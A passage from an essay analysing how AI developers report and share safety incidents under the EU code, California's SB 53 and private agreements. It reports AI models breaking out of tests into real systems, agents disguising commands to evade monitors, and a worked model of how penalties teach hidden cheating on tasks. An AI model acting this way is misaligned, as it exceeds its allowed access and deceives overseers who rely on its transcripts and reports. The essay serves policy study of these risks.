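The weak point is the word "similar". The code counts a model as similar if the developer assumes, based on the information available to it, that the model has materially similar abilities, tendencies and opportunities to act. In July 2026 a developer could have argued that its own model was better behaved than OpenAI's and therefore not similar. The definition also fits the break-ins in Irregular's tests poorly, because they began with a fault in the test's network. Two developers with very different models can hire the same contractor and be exposed to the same fault. A review of historical incidents should identify such a case, but the code lists that review only as an example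 of a method.

The code also allows risk estimates as vague as "moderate". A developer could comply by considering a rival's accident and still report "moderate" risk, and readers couldn't tell whether the accident had any effect on the forecast.

One clause of the code comes close to reference class forecasting. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for the limits of their risk assessments, and one example the code gives of such a limit is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Anthropic, for instance, has repeatedly thought it had stopped exposing models' reasoning during training and then found more cases, which would be a good reason for a wider margin the next time it gives such an assurance.

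The code also requires a forecast of AI progress. Signatories divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories "may take into account" forecasts and surveys "produced with other providers", but a developer can still forecast from its own plans alone, as Kahneman's textbook team did.

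Serious incidents have strict deadlines:

| What the model contributed to | First report due after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

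Developers must update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. Rivals would need this information to judge whether a difference between two projects bears on the cause of an accident. But the reports go to the EU's AI Office and, in some cases, to national authorities. Signatories must take into account any relevant information the AI Office shares with them, but the code does not oblige the office to share any.

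If the break-ins Google learned of in late July were serious breaches under the code, the company had five days to tell the AI Office. Even if it met that deadline, its rivals might have heard nothing until September.

It is also unclear whether Google had to report. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the code leaves open questions about the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. A break-in that did no lasting damage may or may not qualify. The code also leaves a gap for near misses, which developers must consider but need to report only where they seem connected to a serious incident.

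### California's threshold

SB 53 requires developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

| Kind of incident | Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify? |
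|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk leads to harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No known damage on that scale |
| People lose control of a model, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
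| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind is the only one that doesn't require harm. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg 2026) describes an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI's agents wrongly believed the test's scorer would check their transcripts, and that they disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its own monitors read. The agents were clearly deceptive, but it is less clear that they got around OpenAI's controls by deceiving OpenAI.

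Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the threshold. Most of the other 2026 break-ins fit the definitions even less well. They are not known to have injured anyone, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did.

Other developers would learn little from a report that did qualify. The form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to explain the cause. The section on reporting, which CounselStack reproduces, allows officials to send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention other developers. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request.

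From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymized summary, but anonymity is hard to provide in an industry with so few companies. A summary that mentioned hundreds of agents cooperating on a message board would identify OpenAI, but without such details it would be much less useful. Unless other incidents qualify, the first summary could be empty, after a year in which models from four developers broke into real systems. A reader who took it for a complete record would badly underestimate the risk.

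SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, so they could reveal that a company's private estimate was more pessimistic than its published one. These rules discourage developers from deliberately misrepresenting their forecasts, but they do less to correct honest optimism, and nothing in the law requires a developer to consult a rival's record.

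State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the vetoed bill would have required audits, and criticises SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intentions". The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones and for gathering the information lawmakers need to refine those rules.

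The 2026 break-ins weaken that defence. By the summer, they had demonstrated the risk of a model attacking real companies, but officials did not get the information through the law. With a much lower threshold, officials would receive more reports than they could study, since developers have tens of thousands of minor incidents on record. One compromise would be to require a full report of every break-in to a real system, but only a yearly count of failed attempts, along with the number of test runs.

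OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the law into practice, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois and New York have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident.

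### Private arrangements

Unlike the two public rules, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement has developers share information directly with each other. In March 2025, the forum's members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attacks on them and dangerous new abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the forum. But when their models broke into real systems, the news spread through OpenAI's announcement and Irregular's warnings instead, according to public evidence. Members may also have exchanged details privately, but outsiders can't check.

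A wrongly configured test also does not fit easily within such an agreement. It is a weakness in a contractor's network more than in a model, and staff who see the forum as a place to discuss attacks might not think to mention it.

Anthropic drew on its own incidents to set conditions for other organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It asked each of them to commit to a set of practices. Tests must run without internet access by default. Testers must tell the model what it may and may not do, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Anthropic's models had received a false description of this kind before the break-ins. Testers must also monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model breaks the limits.

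Testing firms often work for several developers, so a firm that adopts these practices for Anthropic may well use them for all its clients. A rival can then benefit from the lesson without having read Anthropic's report. But the published practices don't require a tester that finds a fault to warn its other clients. Irregular did warn its other clients in July, and contracts could require testers to do this.

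Outside auditors could spread lessons in the same way. An auditor with several clients could notice that two of them share a fault, but could warn them only if its contracts allowed it.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. Hochberg cites researchers who used public information to score 16 companies on the safety commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. The average company received about half the possible score.

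### Liability, secrets and security

Lawyers have good reason to be wary of incident reports, because a victim could use one as evidence in court. The EU code includes the reassurance that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but a statement in a voluntary code doesn't prevent a lawsuit. Receiving reports may also carry a legal risk. A company that has read about a rival's accident can't easily claim that the same accident in its own tests was unforeseeable, so its lawyers might prefer that nobody at the company read the report.

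Aviation rules addressed this problem by protecting the act of reporting without excusing the accident. An AI rule could similarly bar fines based on a company's own prompt report, while still letting victims sue. Learning about an accident also carries less legal risk once the accident is public. After July 2026, no large developer could plausibly claim it had never heard of a model escaping from a test, even if its staff had not read the details.

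Trade secrets justify limiting some reports more than others. The most useful facts about the break-ins were that a connection was open, what the instructions said, how many runs there were and how the models behaved. None of these reveals how a company trains its models. Explaining why the models behaved that way may require details of their training, which a company could reasonably refuse to give a competitor. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they have to describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

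Publishing details can also help attackers. Hochberg points out that attackers can learn from a software update which flaw it repairs, and that OpenAI's agents read the paper and code behind their test to work out how they would be scored. A future model might read an incident report for the same purpose. *Coordinated disclosure*, a partial solution from computer security, has the finder of a flaw tell the affected companies privately and usually publish it only once a fix exists. That suits an unknown software flaw like the one OpenAI's models used. The risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to keep quiet about an open connection, because any tester can close it as soon as they hear about it.

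### When a fix hides the problem

Hochberg raises a subtler difficulty. A developer may sincerely report that it has fixed a problem when it has only taught the model to hide it. The same danger leads developers to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a penalty in training would teach an AI model to hide a problem.

Suppose that completing a task earns an AI model a reward of 1. Cheating costs it 0.05 in effort, and hiding the cheating costs another 0.1. A monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 20 percent of hidden cheating, and the model loses the reward whenever the monitor catches it. The average payoffs are then:

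- open cheating: 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05
- hidden cheating: 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.65
- giving up on a task it can't solve honestly: 0

On impossible tasks, training therefore moves the model towards hidden cheating. The monitor now flags 20 percent of the model's attempts instead of 90 percent, although the model cheats just as often. A penalty favours hidden over open cheating whenever the gap between the two detection rates is larger than what the model loses by hiding. In this example, giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor caught more than 85 percent of hidden cheating.

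Nobody has tested whether these conditions hold when companies train large language models. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models wrote code and a detector looked for signs of deception. In 119 of them, the final model got a low deception score, but in 75 of those 119, the model's pass rate was over 10 percentage points higher on the tests it could see than on the full set. Such a gap may reflect poor work instead of cheating, but it shows that a low detector score is weak evidence that a model behaves well.

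In the same data, gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty but in only 13 of 90 runs with the strongest one, so the data do not show that penalties made matters worse. Hochberg's argument is therefore a reason to check whether a fix worked, but it does not justify assuming that the fix failed.

Developers also have reason to share more information about fixes. If a company reports only that incidents stopped after it changed its training, rivals may copy a change that merely hid them. Hochberg proposes that developers report whether they penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether a monitor that played no part in training confirmed the result. A developer can remove the cause by repairing the flaw that rewarded cheating. It can also reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI has begun to do.

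Companies may react to penalties in a similar way, although Hochberg's mathematics doesn't cover penalties. If companies are fined for each reported incident, one that never looks for incidents pays nothing. Many incidents may go unreported even without such fines. Hochberg cites a medical review from 2000 estimating that 50 to 96 percent of adverse events went unreported.

### Independent investigations

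METR's proposal addresses several of these objections by having independent researchers, rather than the developer's competitors, see the evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly.

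The researchers would try to find out how the model's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, which parts of its training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would remove the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they might retrain a model without some of that data to see whether its behaviour changed. They could then publish the cause without revealing the company's methods.

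OpenAI published its own detailed account of the incident, but it was outsiders, METR and Redwood Research, who found how often the agents had succeeded in disguising their commands. That figure matters to anyone deciding whether the incident met California's definition, and to any rival that relies on transcripts to catch misbehaviour.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Rivals need some of those facts almost immediately. A developer that knows a contractor's tests may have an open connection has enough reason to stop them, even if nobody yet understands why the models misused it. Irregular's warning to OpenAI took two days, while Anthropic needed six weeks to learn that its first explanation of its models' behaviour was wrong.

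Investigations like these still depend on a developer's invitation, because METR can't require a company to open its records. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline. Hochberg concludes that no body appears to have both the access and the authority to collect reports of every kind of incident from every developer, and that creating one would probably take new regulation or a wider mandate for an existing regulator.
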